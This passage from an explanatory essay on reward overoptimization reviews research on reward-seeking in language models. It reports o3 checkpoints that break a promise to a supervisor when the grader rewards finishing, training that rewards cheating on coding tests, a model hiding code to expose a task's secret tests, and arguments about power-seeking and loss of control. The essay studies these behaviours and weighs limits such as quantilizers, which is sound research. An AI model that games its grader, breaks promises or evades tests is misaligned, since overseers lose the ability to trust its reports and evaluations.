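The theorems assume a perfect maximizer, while the measured curves come from much weaker systems. Gao and colleagues' policies found the reward model's errors by trial and error. A policy that understood how it was being scored could look for errors deliberately, including errors that sampling from the base policy would never reveal. This would be adversarial Goodhart, with the trained policy as the agent exploiting the measure. In 2022 Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws "may break down" once models became capable of this, and suggested the change could be abrupt. Pan and colleagues had already seen abrupt changes as agents in simulators became more capable.

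Reward-seeking is hard to test for because a model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers want whenever the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what models believe. One copy of a model was trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, saying that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy uses the style it was told the grader prefers more than the other copy does, the model is favoring the grader's preference over the users'.

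The documents must contrast the parties' preferences, because when they described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. To check the method, the researchers also applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

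Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint and gave them 14 kinds of coding task. Averaged over the tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, though the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main kinds of task. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

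Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so a developer who tested only the early checkpoint would have badly underestimated how much the later model's honesty depended on the grader. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make the model honest when it believed that honesty would score well. A model that behaves well in a test could be doing so for the same reason, because it believes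 that good behaviour will score well.

Training that rewarded cheating on coding tests had a similar effect. On one coding choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from newer models. In an evaluation by the testing organization METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered the model's reward in training, which suggests the model was using it to score well.

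The trend comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. Reading the invented documents could have changed the models in unintended ways, and the models didn't always recall them during a task. The researchers had to refine their procedure repeatedly before it worked, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Their results give a reason to doubt that the older curves extend to such models, but they don't provide new curves because the researchers didn't measure how true reward changes with optimization pressure.

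### The case for a limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimization as a matter of principle. Training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and model size are finite. The objective also never fully captures what its developers want. Some gap between intention and behaviour is therefore certain, and nobody can work out how the tails of that gap compare with those of the true goal, because nobody can write that goal down. Maier and colleagues conclude that the point at which optimization turns harmful can't be located in advance, and that harm is a "plausible default".

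Some researchers argue that capable agents with almost any goal benefit from acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, so optimizing a learned reward too far could lead to an irreversible loss of control. They propose stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting model capacity.

Part of this argument is too quick, because an imperfect learned reward does not always cause much harm. If its error is small everywhere, the 2ε bound implies that the harm is small too, however strong the optimizer is. The tail theorems cover only particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite philosophers, including David Thorstad, who dispute that capable agents will generally seek power.

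A more serious objection is that the argument undermines the remedy it proposes. If the breaking point can't be located, nobody can tell whether a proposed limit comes before it, or how large a safety margin should be. The limit might come far too late, or it might give up great benefits for nothing. Maier and colleagues could reply that when the loss is irreversible, stopping too early is better than stopping too late, but this only supports caution and doesn't determine where to stop.

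One partial answer is the *quantilizer*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Cross and colleagues favour. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the actions that a base policy might take, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so average harm can grow by at most the same factor. If the base policy causes one serious accident in 100,000 tasks, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes at most one in 1,000, wherever the errors in its reward are. Developers can therefore set this limit without locating the breaking point, provided they know how often the base policy causes harm. However, the quantilizer can never do anything the base policy would not. At q = 1%, it moves at most 4.6 nats from that policy, less than half the distance that Gao and colleagues covered with best-of-n.
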